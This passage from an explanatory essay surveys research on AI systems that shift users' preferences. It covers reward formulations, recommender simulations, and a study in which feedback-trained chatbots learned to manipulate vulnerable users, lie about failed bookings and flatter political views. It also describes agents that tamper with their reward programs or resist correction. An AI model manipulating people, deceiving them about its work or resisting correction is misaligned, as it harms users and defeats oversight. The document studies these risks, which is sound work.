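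The theorem turns a problem with changing rewards into one with a fixed reward, but it takes U as an input. The resulting problem is well defined, but the formula does not show that U is the right function. The same is true of the single function that a designer can build from a riggable learning process.

### Learning the objective itself

Perhaps the assistant could learn U as well. If there is a fixed fact about how the person wants her changing tastes to count, a designer could make that fact the static θ and move her current taste into the world state. The original reduction would then apply, with a set of possible utility functions over whole interactions in place of Θ.

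Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could find such a fact, and they question whether it exists. When the assistant asks her how to weigh her past and future tastes, her answer depends on her beliefs and preferences at that moment, and she may answer differently next year. To recover a single answer, the assistant would need either a correct model of how her changing views distort her replies or a reply from an ideally informed and impartial version of her. Carroll and colleagues think it can get neither. Their argument is less decisive for narrow tasks, where someone may have a stable view about a change she expects. For example, she may want to learn to enjoy vegetables.

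They also argue that the transition probabilities and rewards may not be enough to identify the right objective, even if one exists. In one of their examples, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. He doesn't want to see them, but if he did, he would come to believe them and want more. In the other, an assistant can nudge Diana to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired on the couch, but once she has energy she is glad of it. The two DR-MDPs have identical transition probabilities and rewards, so any objective that depends only on the mathematical structure must treat them the same way. Yet many people would want the assistant to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana.

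Carroll and colleagues accept that the examples are the same partly because they omit relevant details, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false, but think it unlikely that designers could elicit every such detail and express it as a reward. Even if the state included those details, someone would have to decide how they affect the objective. So although the extended POMDP can represent influence, which the static one cannot, it does not determine what the assistant should maximise.

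## Why would an assistant change the reward it is meant to serve?

Changing what a person wants can be easier than giving her what she already wants. An assistant that maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by the taste the person has at that step, has a reason to change her taste whenever a different one would earn more reward. Adding one action to the drinks example shows this.

### Persuading instead of asking

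Suppose the assistant can persuade the person to like coffee. Persuasion has a reward of −1, the same as asking a question, and it turns anyone into a coffee-lover before the drink arrives. As before, coffee is worth 10 to a coffee-lover and tea is worth 6 to a tea-lover. The person is equally likely to be either, and their answers are reliable.

| Plan | Expected return by her taste when the drink arrives | Expected return by her original taste |
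|---|---|---|
| Make coffee at once | 5 | 5 |
| Ask, then make what she wants | 7 | 7 |
| Persuade her, then make coffee | 9 | 4 |

Persuasion is the best plan under real-time reward, because she always likes coffee by the time she receives it. But it is the worst of the three plans when judged by her original taste, because half the time she originally wanted tea, and the assistant also loses 1 unit of reward for changing her mind.

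Persuasion earns 4 more than making coffee at once, and the gain has two sources. An assistant that learned her taste for free would earn 8 on average, so removing the uncertainty adds 3. Turning the tea-lovers into coffee-lovers raises the average from 8 to 10, which adds another 2, and persuasion carries a penalty of 1. Asking also removes the uncertainty for a penalty of 1, but half of the people still prefer tea, which can earn only 6.

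Either source alone can be enough. If the assistant already knows that she wants tea, there is no uncertainty to remove, but persuading her still earns 9, compared with 6 for making tea. If tea were worth 10 to a tea-lover, neither taste would be easier to satisfy, and persuading and asking would both earn 9. But if her answers were right only 90% of the time in that case, asking would earn 8 and persuading would still earn 9, because the assistant doesn't need to ask someone whose taste it has just set. The assistant therefore has more reason to influence people who have trouble explaining what they want.

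Whom the assistant persuades depends on c, the penalty for persuading someone. Persuading everyone earns 10 − c. Asking first and then persuading only the tea-lovers earns 9 − c/2. Asking and making the drink she names earns 7. When c is below 2, the assistant persuades everyone, and when c is above 4, it persuades nobody. In between, it asks what she wants and changes her taste if she says tea. At c = 3, for example, this plan earns 7.5 and the other two earn 7. In this range, the assistant asks in order to find out whether she is worth persuading, whereas in the static model it asked only to serve her better.

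An assistant that plans with the static model would never persuade anyone, because it expects a return of only 4 from doing so. Many real systems have no such model and learn by trial and error which actions lead to clicks or good ratings. Carroll and colleagues point out that these systems learn to exploit how users' preferences change, just as they exploit the rest of the environment. A recommender system trained for long-term engagement receives each click from the user as she is at that moment, so maximising total clicks amounts to maximising real-time reward. The reward that the system treats as right then depends on its own policy, as in riggable learning.

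### When influence pays for itself

Persuasion increases the assistant's reward within a single drink. Other kinds of influence reduce its reward at first, and the assistant makes up the loss only later. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, Carroll and colleagues give influence a reward of −100 while Bob still has his original preferences and 100 at each step afterwards. We can set the reward for doing nothing at 10 a step, the value in the matching example of Diana and the exercise nudges.

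| Number of steps | Do nothing throughout | Influence Bob at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

Influence is the better plan for three or more steps. That would still be true if doing nothing were worth 0, but the two plans would then tie at two steps.

Increasing the −100 penalty for becoming a conspiracy theorist only delays the change. Influence becomes optimal at 13 steps if its first step is worth −1,000, and at 113 steps if its first step is worth −10,000. Bob's original self could ask for a penalty that grows with the number of steps, so that influence is never optimal. Carroll and colleagues reply that the later Bob could then raise his own ratings to make influence optimal again, and the two versions of Bob could keep raising the penalty and the ratings in response to each other forever.

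They also prove a general result about long horizons. It covers finite, deterministic problems with two reward functions, in which the person starts with one, acquires the other only if the assistant takes a particular action, and never changes back. Each step is scored by the person's current reward function. If the assistant can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than under the best policy that never influences her, every optimal policy influences her once the horizon is long enough. This is because reaching and taking the influencing action loses only a limited amount of reward, while the advantage afterwards grows in proportion to the number of steps.

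Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he returns to his original preferences when the assistant stops, but a permanent change of taste in the drinks example satisfies its conditions. Suppose the assistant knows the person is a tea-lover, serves her one drink a day and can convert her permanently to coffee for a penalty of 100. Over H days, tea earns 6H, while persuasion followed by coffee earns 10H − 100, so persuasion earns more if H is greater than 25. Discounting limits the benefit of persuasion much as a short horizon does. With an infinite series of drinks, the extra 4 a day is worth 4/(1 − γ), which exceeds 100 only if the discount factor γ is above 0.96.

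The result depends on adding up rewards from different versions of the same person as though they shared one scale. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the person prefers to be left alone whichever reward function she has:

| Assistant's action | Reward with her original reward function | Reward after influence |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 25 |
| Influence her | 0 | 20 |

Influence lasts only until the assistant next leaves her alone. Leaving her alone for all three steps earns 15, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Influence therefore yields more real-time reward, even though she opposes it before and after, simply because she gives higher numbers while influenced.

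### Short horizons are not safe either

Influence can take many steps to benefit the assistant, so a designer might train the assistant to consider only the next step. This removes some kinds of influence. An assistant that looks two steps ahead would leave Bob alone, and an assistant trained on single steps cannot learn a strategy that takes ten steps.

But short horizons can also encourage influence, because the system ignores later losses in reward. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more at first but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. Suppose, for illustration, that news is worth 5 and clickbait 8 to a user who trusts the system, and that everything is worth 1 to a disillusioned user. A system that considers only the next step always chooses clickbait. Over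 ten steps it earns 8 + 9 × 1 = 17, while showing news throughout would earn 50.

Planning two steps ahead changes the system's first choice to news, because news followed by clickbait earns 13 and clickbait followed by anything else earns 9. If the interaction ends after two steps, the system shows clickbait on the second, when there is no later reward to lose. If it makes a new two-step plan after every step, it shows news each time, because it always replans before reaching the clickbait step.

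YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues warn that longer horizons could also let a recommender discover how to make users addicted, which takes many steps to learn and many more to increase the total reward. Different kinds of influence can be optimal over different ranges of horizons. In one of their constructed problems, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step, while influence earns −10 for each of the first two steps, then 9, falling by 1 each step after that. Influence is the best plan only for horizons from 6 to 15. They also construct a problem in which influence is optimal only at odd horizons, though they don't expect to meet such cases in practice.

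It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is optimising. YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose videos to maximise watch time over the user's whole session. Even if such a system plans only its next recommendation, its reward includes watch time from the rest of the session, which depends partly on its later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system should eventually produce the same behaviour as planning over a long horizon.

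### Preferences, beliefs and feedback

These examples show that the incentive exists, but not whether trained systems act on it. To test that, researchers have to distinguish a change in what someone wants from two other changes that can raise a system's measured reward. Suppose a tea-lover's assistant would like to serve coffee.

- It could change her preferences, so that she enjoys coffee more than tea.
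- It could change her beliefs, for example by telling her falsely that the tea has run out. She then accepts coffee but would still rather have tea.
- It could change her feedback, for example by flattering her until she gives a good rating to a drink she didn't enjoy.

In the drinks example, only the first changes θ. Carroll and colleagues also include beliefs in θ, because methods that learn a reward from behaviour usually can't separate beliefs from preferences. The distinction still matters for interpreting experiments, since correcting a false belief may restore someone's original choice, while a changed preference can persist after they know all the facts.

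### Simulated recommenders

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses simulated users so that preferences can be measured directly. Each user has a preference, represented as an angle, and engagement is higher when an item matches it. At each step, the recommender offers several items and the user picks one, usually but not always one she likes. Her preference then shifts slightly towards whatever she expects to find convenient, given the items she has been seeing.

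The users began with preferences near 130°. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their preferences were near 80° or 270°, so a recommender could earn more engagement by shifting preferences towards those values. This resembles the first advantage of persuasion, because a more predictable person is easier to satisfy. The researchers then trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step and another to maximise it over the whole interaction. The table gives the total engagement with the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated interactions.

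| Preferences used to score the chosen items | Next-step recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Her initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those she would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender looks 31% better by current preferences but worse by the other two measures. It moved users far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The next-step recommender had a similar but smaller effect, which fits the theory that a short horizon reduces some influence without removing it. A company that sees only clicks would see something close to the top row and would probably choose the long-horizon system.

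This is good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can find and use an opportunity to change users' preferences. It doesn't show how often real platforms offer one, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the incentive would affect the recommender's behaviour. They took the rule for how preferences change from an economic theory, and caution that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. They also use "preference" to mean only the quantity that predicts a user's next choice, which may differ from what she would want on reflection.

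### Language models trained on user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots instead of recommenders and measured feedback instead of preferences. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the latest version of the chatbot, then trained it towards replies with a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down. They used 128,000 different opening situations of four kinds.

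| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful | Encourage it | Feedback |
| A booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking | Beliefs and feedback |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks | The user's simulated action, and then feedback |
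| A user asks about politics | Agree strongly, however extreme the view | Feedback |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, in conversations with only one or two replies from the chatbot, so it didn't require longer planning. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. Williams and colleagues attribute this to their training method, which works poorly over long horizons, so it isn't evidence that long horizons are harmless.

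In the therapy setting, the researchers also divided users into those who would reward harmful encouragement and those who would not. Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised vulnerable users from descriptions of their character, which suggested gullibility in the paper's main example, but the result also held without such an obvious clue. An assistant that asks people their taste and then persuades only the tea-lovers follows the same pattern. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't distinguish this chatbot from the original model, since it behaved normally with nearly everyone. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of the training data in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about success but learned to steer users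 away from booking.

None of this measures a change in preferences. A user who wanted to take drugs at the start of a therapy chat still wanted to at the end, and the chatbot earned its reward by approving. The action-advice task comes closest to measuring such a change, because the chatbot made users more likely to do something they were unsure about. However, Williams and colleagues set up the simulation so that users who took the harmful action had a good experience and gave higher ratings later, a setup they acknowledge is unrealistic. They argue that the study is relevant as long as a small fraction of real users give feedback that a chatbot can exploit with harmful replies.

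Williams and colleagues did not study real users, partly for ethical reasons, but they cite a study by Wen and colleagues that used human evaluators. Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback can teach a language model to mislead people into approving wrong answers to factual and programming questions. In that study, the model changed the beliefs of people who were trying to judge accuracy.

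### Studies with people

Recent experiments with people address the other half of the question, whether conversations with an assistant change what its users want, but several measure something related instead. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), 1,000 people talked to assistants with assigned personalities and opinions. They rated assistants that shared their opinions as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. These ratings don't show whether the assistants persuaded anyone, but they do suggest that training for high ratings would reward agreement with real users, as it did with simulated ones.

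*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over repeated conversations with personalised and other chatbots. In every group, participants came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. The changes were similar across the groups, so personalisation can't explain them. The study does not claim that closeness caused the extra disclosure. It shows that people's relationship with an assistant changes over time, but it doesn't show that their wishes about other things change.

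*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer to measuring preferences. Participants completed 12 sessions with an assigned chatbot over three weeks, and the title states the main finding. How satisfying someone finds other people is part of how she values their company, so this could be a change in θ. Alternatively, human conversation could be as good as before and only seem worse next to a chatbot that always agrees. The study also asked participants to compare chatbots with human interaction, but the initial question was about chatbots in general and the weekly ones were about the participant's own chatbot. The answers before and after therefore don't measure quite the same preference.

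*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. In two of its experiments, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, so many people got the partner they hadn't chosen. After messaging for five minutes, participants said which they would choose in future. Only those who had originally chosen the AI rated its support as better than a person's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, whether or not they had chosen it at first. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

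Shi and colleagues then ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. The participants' preferences shifted towards discussing personal issues with AI and away from talking to humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

These studies measured stated preferences, and because participants were randomly assigned, the short conversations probably caused the change. But the conversations may have changed what people believed about AI instead of what they wanted from a listener. Beforehand, participants expected a person to be more supportive and an AI to be less judgemental, and these expectations were the strongest predictors of their choice. Someone who wants a supportive listener and finds the AI more supportive than she expected will choose it more often, even if θ stays the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers would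 need to test whether people's choices still shift when their expectations don't change.

The experiments also gave the AI no incentive to change what people want. The designers told it to be supportive, and its instructions gave it no reward for being chosen again. The experiments therefore show that an assistant can shift a person's stated preferences without such an incentive. The simulated recommenders show that training can exploit such a shift when later engagement counts as reward. A direct test would train assistants on different reward horizons with real users and measure what those users want before, during and after the interactions.

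## Which reward should count when the agent can change it?

If an assistant can change what a person wants, its designers have to decide which of her possible tastes it should serve. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers. Let rₜ(θ) be the reward that someone with parameter θ would give to step t, written earlier as R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁). The interaction has H steps, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing at every step.

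| Objective | What the assistant maximises in expectation | Why it appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ rₜ(θₜ) | Each moment matters to the person living through it |
| Final reward | Σₜ rₜ(θ_H) | People often judge best in hindsight |
| Initial reward | Σₜ rₜ(θ₀) | Later tastes don't count, so there seems to be no reason to change them |
| Natural-shifts reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under π_noop) rₜ(θ) | Tastes may develop, but only as they would without the assistant |
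| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies under which θ develops as it does under π_noop | It rules out influence altogether |
| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ), for the current step only | An assistant that ignores the future can't plan to profit from a new taste |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ rₜ(θ*), for a θ* the designer picks | One taste may be the right one |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every θ must rate the policy at least as highly as π_noop | No version of the person should be worse off for having the assistant |

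Carroll and colleagues try these objectives on several small problems. Three are familiar: Bob and the conspiracy theories, Diana and the exercise nudges, and the reader who can get ordinary news or clickbait. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but doesn't pursue it. An assistant could motivate him to, but he would hate being a poet.

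The next table gives the best plan under each objective when the person starts with their original preferences. It omits privileged reward because the best plan under that objective depends on the θ* that the designer picks.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step | Nudge her |
| Final | Convert him | Make him a poet until the last step | News | Nudge her |
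| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Natural-shifts | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Clickbait | Leave her alone |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News | Leave her alone |

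Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid all three of converting Bob, making Derek miserable, and showing clickbait. In these problems, they do so by leading the agent never to act, which avoids clickbait because the reader gets news by default.

### Judging by the present or by hindsight

Real-time reward can favour changing a person's taste, as it did in the persuasion example. Suppose a known tea-lover gets one drink a day for three days, and a single cup of coffee turns her into a coffee-lover for good. The rewards are the usual 6 for giving tea to a tea-lover and 10 for giving coffee to a coffee-lover. Tea every day earns 18. Coffee every day earns nothing on the first day and 10 on each of the other two, for a total of 20, so the assistant gives her coffee and changes her taste.

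Final reward makes conversion even more attractive, because her original taste no longer counts once it has gone. Coffee every day now earns 30. Even over a single day, coffee earns 10 and tea earns 6. In Derek's case, the assistant has him write until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he is ambitious again when he looks back and approves of the years he hated.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading all of it, when it may have flattered or misled them. This comparison works if a step is one word or word fragment, since the rating then comes after the last step. If a step is a whole reply, the same training looks myopic, because it considers only the next reply. A designer can therefore adopt one of these objectives without meaning to.

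### The reluctant poet and lock-in

Judging outcomes by a person's initial reward seems safer, since the assistant gains nothing merely from changing the person's tastes. But the best outcome by that measure may still change the person. Derek's initial reward favors becoming a poet, for example, but becoming one changes his reward function so that he dislikes poetry.

After he changes, Derek rates each step as a poet at −10. If his ambitious self would have rated each step at 10, five steps are worth 50 by his initial reward function and −50 by the one he has while living through them. The assistant would make the same plan even if he came to rate the steps at −1,000, because it doesn't count his later ratings.

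Natural-shifts reward leads to the same recommendation, because Derek would stay ambitious if nobody intervened. Privileged reward does too if the designer decides that the ambitious Derek is the real one. The person's own reward function can still change even when the one that scores the outcome is fixed.

Optimizing the initial reward can also keep a person from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the assistant starts, its best plan under that reward is to keep showing them to him and to draw him back in if he begins to doubt them. Asking him again every few months what he wants may not help, because if he still believes the theories, he will say he wants to keep believing them.

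Another of their examples comes from a cooking video game in which a person and a robot work together. The person likes delivering finished dishes, but would come to enjoy handling onions if he tried it. Time spent on onions is wasted according to his initial reward, so the robot has a reason to block him from putting his first onion in the pot, even when adding it would raise the team's score.

Natural-shifts reward avoids some lock-in by letting tastes develop as they would have without the assistant, much like the counterfactual method for repairing a riggable learning process. It gives up any improvement that only the assistant could produce. Someone must also define "without the assistant". For a social media feed, researchers have used chronological posts, random posts and no platform at all as the baseline, and these can lead to different tastes.

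Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids every policy that changes how θ evolves. If the tea-lover asks to try coffee, the assistant has to refuse, because one cup would change her taste. The same constraint would prevent a tutor or a therapy chatbot from doing its job.

### When every possible self has a veto

ParetoUD allows influence that nobody could object to. The letters "UD" stand for unambiguous desirability. A policy π has this property if

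EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward scored by θ throughout, and a θ is reachable if some policy could give it to the person. Among the policies that pass, the assistant must choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one θ without being worse for another. Each θ compares two policies on its own scale, so the designer doesn't have to decide how a coffee-lover's 10 compares with a tea-lover's 6.

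ParetoUD works well when a person's possible selves all dislike the status quo. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each possible future Taylor would prefer their own career, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst, so the criterion lets the assistant encourage either career.

More often, at least one of a person's selves objects to every option except inaction. Bob's original reward function rules out every conspiracy video, and Diana doesn't want nudges while she is tired, so only inaction passes in either case. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran are less favourable, arguing that robustness to every reward function makes alignment trivial unless designers add some account of which preference changes are good.

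The veto also applies to reward functions the person may never have. Suppose the wrong drink is worth −1 instead of 0, and doing nothing is worth 0. Tea on all three days is worth 18 to the tea-lover, but −3 by the reward function of the coffee-lover she would become if the assistant served her coffee. The plan fails because −3 is worse than doing nothing. Two teas and a coffee are worth 11 to the tea-lover and 8 to the coffee-lover, so that plan passes. Any plan that gives her drinks must therefore include some coffee, to satisfy a preference she would have only if the assistant created it.

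ParetoUD can also allow influence that leaves someone feeling worse. Carroll and colleagues describe Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, so that he drinks two. Two units score higher than one under all his possible reward functions, so the policy satisfies ParetoUD. But he is now anxious, and his reward at each step has fallen from −1 to −5. The comparison doesn't capture this because each reward function scores both policies with the same level of anxiety, so none compares being calm with being anxious.

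### Two problems with the same mathematics

Carroll and colleagues' unidentifiability argument is meant to show that no formula can avoid all of these failures if it depends only on the transitions and rewards. These are the same for Bob and Diana, so if the agent should nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, every such formula gives the wrong result for one of them.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the judgement that the assistant should nudge Diana. Carroll and colleagues are cautious about this, rating leaving her alone as roughly acceptable and nudging her as hard to assess. Someone who thinks an assistant should respect a tired person's refusal can accept a rule under which it does nothing in both cases. The argument is stronger against designers who want to improve people's habits, because their assistant must tell good influence from bad.

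One reply is to add the missing details to the state, so that an objective could exclude preferences based on false beliefs. This would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, but only because the designer has decided that false beliefs disqualify a preference and that poor health doesn't disqualify a refusal.

The extra detail is also hard to infer from people's choices. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral preferences shift over time, concludes that choice-based methods have fundamental difficulty determining how and why someone changed. Yet the main reason to discount Bob's later wishes is how he came to want conspiracy theories.

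Another answer is to ask people what they would like to want. The reward functions in a DR-MDP score actions and world states, but not changes from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding preferences about preferences could help capture autonomy. For example, Diana might dislike the nudge but still want to become someone who exercises, while Bob doesn't want to become a believer.

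In the persuasion example, persuading a known tea-lover to prefer coffee and serving her one cup earns 9 in real-time reward, compared with 6 for making tea. If she also rates having her taste changed at −5, persuasion earns 4, so the assistant makes tea. But once her taste has changed, she may be glad of it and rate the change at +5, for a total of 14. The designer again has to decide which of the two ratings counts.

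This would be a smaller problem if people's views about their own preferences were more stable than the preferences themselves. Carroll and colleagues cite the economist David George for the view that they usually are more stable. This is plausible for smoking, since many people who want a cigarette also want to stop wanting one, but less so for Bob, because conspiracy theories often include a flattering account of the people who believe them. An assistant that learned to satisfy people's preferences about their preferences would also have a reason to influence those views.

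### Rewards that ignore future changes

Designers can try to remove the assistant's reason to change the taste it serves, instead of finding the right taste to serve. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies a related problem in which an agent can interfere with the program that computes its reward. In the paper's test world, the agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but the program initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The user corrects the program if the agent passes by, and the agent can also step on tiles that switch the program's settings.

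| What the agent maximises | What it does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever its program will report | Sets the program to reward both, then collects both | It tampers |
| Its current reward function, anticipating later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks | It resists correction |
| Its current reward function, ignoring later changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds | It may undo its own work |
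| The user's true reward, learned from evidence | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | It needs a correct human model |
| The reward the user would have set under a safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds | It may ignore a real correction |

The two current-reward designs use the same formula. At step k the agent maximises Σₜ R(sₜ; θₖ), scoring the whole future by its current reward function. If it foresees that a changed reward function will change its own later actions, it protects the current one. Such an assistant would keep a tea-lover away from coffee so that it never ends up serving coffee.

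If the agent is designed to ignore later changes, it plans as though it will always have today's reward function. It has no reason to prevent or cause a change, but its actions can be inconsistent over time. For example, it might fill the cupboard with tea on Monday and clear it out for coffee on Tuesday.

In an assistance game, the agent learns the true reward and can plan for a correction without resisting it. Of the two current-reward designs, the one that anticipates later changes resists correction, and the one that ignores them can't plan for it. But Everitt and colleagues warn that an incentive to learn can be harmful, since an agent might forcibly interrogate the user to find out more. The agent's model of the human can also fail on feedback that the agent has corrupted.

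These guarantees apply less well to a person's preferences than to a program's reward function. The proof for the design that ignores later changes assumes that the reward function is "private", meaning that it has no direct effect on the rest of the world. A file on a computer may meet this condition, but a person's tastes do not, because she acts on them. For example, someone who acquires a taste for cooking will cook more. An assistant whose current reward function values finished meals therefore has a reason to give her that taste, even though it scores every future meal by her present preferences.

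### Cutting the path through a person's preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) drops the assumption of privacy. It divides the state into an ordinary part and a "delicate" part, such as political views or personal tastes, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage deliberately. An action can raise the reward either through the ordinary state or by changing the delicate state. A path-specific objective doesn't count effects that pass through the delicate state.

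The assistant chooses an action in three steps.

1. It takes a default action, such as doing nothing, and predicts how the person's preferences would develop after it.
2. For each action it is considering, it simulates the rest of the world with those predicted preferences in place, whatever the action would really do to them.
3. It picks the action with the highest return in the simulation.

In the drinks example, persuading a known tea-lover to prefer coffee and then serving it earns −1 in the simulation, because the simulated person still wants tea, while making tea earns 6. Similarly, the assistant whose goal is finished meals gains nothing from encouraging a taste for cooking, because the simulated person never acquires it.

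Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent fetching ice cream. The long way round is worth 1 because the ice cream melts. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the path, and an ordinary agent would push them into the river. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the simulation leaves the person on the path even after a push, so the agent takes the long way. The agent still takes the short way if the person falls in by accident, so it can adapt to changes that it has no reason to cause.

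The method therefore avoids one form of lock-in. If a visit to a friend's house leads the tea-lover to prefer coffee, the assistant can start from her new taste the next time it acts, and it has no reason to change her preference back to tea.

However, the method doesn't guarantee that her taste stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues also test simulated news recommenders whose users become more interested in any topic they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift with little loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes an assistant safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. The researchers acknowledge that stability is hard to prove. The state is not stable, for instance, if the content that a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them.

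The simulation needs a causal model of how preferences develop, and experiments alone cannot supply everything that model requires over more than one step. Someone must also choose the default. Carroll and colleagues group the method with natural-shifts reward because it scores the outcome by the preferences that would follow from the default. Derek would stay ambitious by default, so the assistant still has a reason to make him a poet, and his later unhappiness doesn't appear in the simulation. The method removes the incentive to use a change in preferences as a means, but the designer still chooses whose preferences count.

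### Older arguments about changing selves

Philosophers asked how a person should choose for her future selves before anyone asked the same about machines. Carroll and colleagues survey their answers and match some of them to the objectives above. They describe Parfit's present-aim theory, under which people should act on their current aims and give no special weight to future ones, as close to initial reward. Parfit contrasts it with a self-interest theory, under which people should do what is best for them in the long run. That theory has no obvious formula because it doesn't specify which self decides what is best. Parfit also doubts that anyone can judge a life from outside time, since every judgement is made at some moment within it.

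Richard Pettigrew proposes a weighted average of what the different selves value. In the three-day example, with the wrong drink again worth 0, suppose the coffee-lover gets weight w and the tea-lover gets 1 − w. Tea every day is worth 18(1 − w) and coffee every day is worth 30w, so coffee is better when w is above 3/8. Using the formula requires a common scale for the two selves' values and a reason for choosing a particular w.

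Carroll and colleagues add that people who revise the weights at each decision can end up with inconsistent plans. Suppose a tea-lover always gives her current self a weight of 0.7. She values a cup of tea at 4.2 and a coffee at 3, so she plans to drink tea all week. After one coffee at a friend's house, she values coffee at 7 and tea at 1.8, and she abandons the plan. They also question whether the weights are separate from the rewards, since Bob's original reward function already expresses what he thinks of becoming a contented conspiracy theorist.

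L. A. Paul, in the same survey, is more sceptical. She and Agnes Callard argue that people have no rational basis for decisions that change the self, because those decisions also change the standards for judging them. This is a serious objection to trying to compute the right choice. But it offers no guidance on what an assistant should do, and doing nothing is also a choice that affects who someone becomes.

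The narrower question of when it is acceptable to nudge someone else may be easier to answer. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards by her own judgement. By that test, the assistant is allowed to persuade the tea-lover to like coffee. Pettigrew objects that manipulation can produce the approval that is supposed to justify it, and requires the person's agreement both before and after the nudge. This rules out persuading a tea-lover who doesn't want to be persuaded, but it also rules out nudging Diana. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to policies with many steps.

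### One ideal reward

All of this would be unnecessary if there were one reward function that a person should have her assistant serve. Roderick Firth's ideal observer is an impartial judge who knows and perceives everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. Either could supply a θ* that stays fixed while the person's actual tastes change, which would restore the original reduction to a POMDP.

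This is the best defence of a static reward, because it explains how someone's tastes can change while she is still wrong about what is good for her. If a fully informed Bob would reject the conspiracy theories and a fully informed Diana would welcome the exercise, it also gives the assistant a reason to treat them differently.

θ* is hard to connect to evidence because the person can't enter the ideal state and report back. The assistant has to infer it from the behaviour of someone who is misinformed, tired or already influenced. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that behaviour alone can't show how the person's actual choices differ from their ideal ones. Two designers with different ideas of what Derek would want if he knew everything could watch the same behaviour and reach opposite conclusions about whether he should write.
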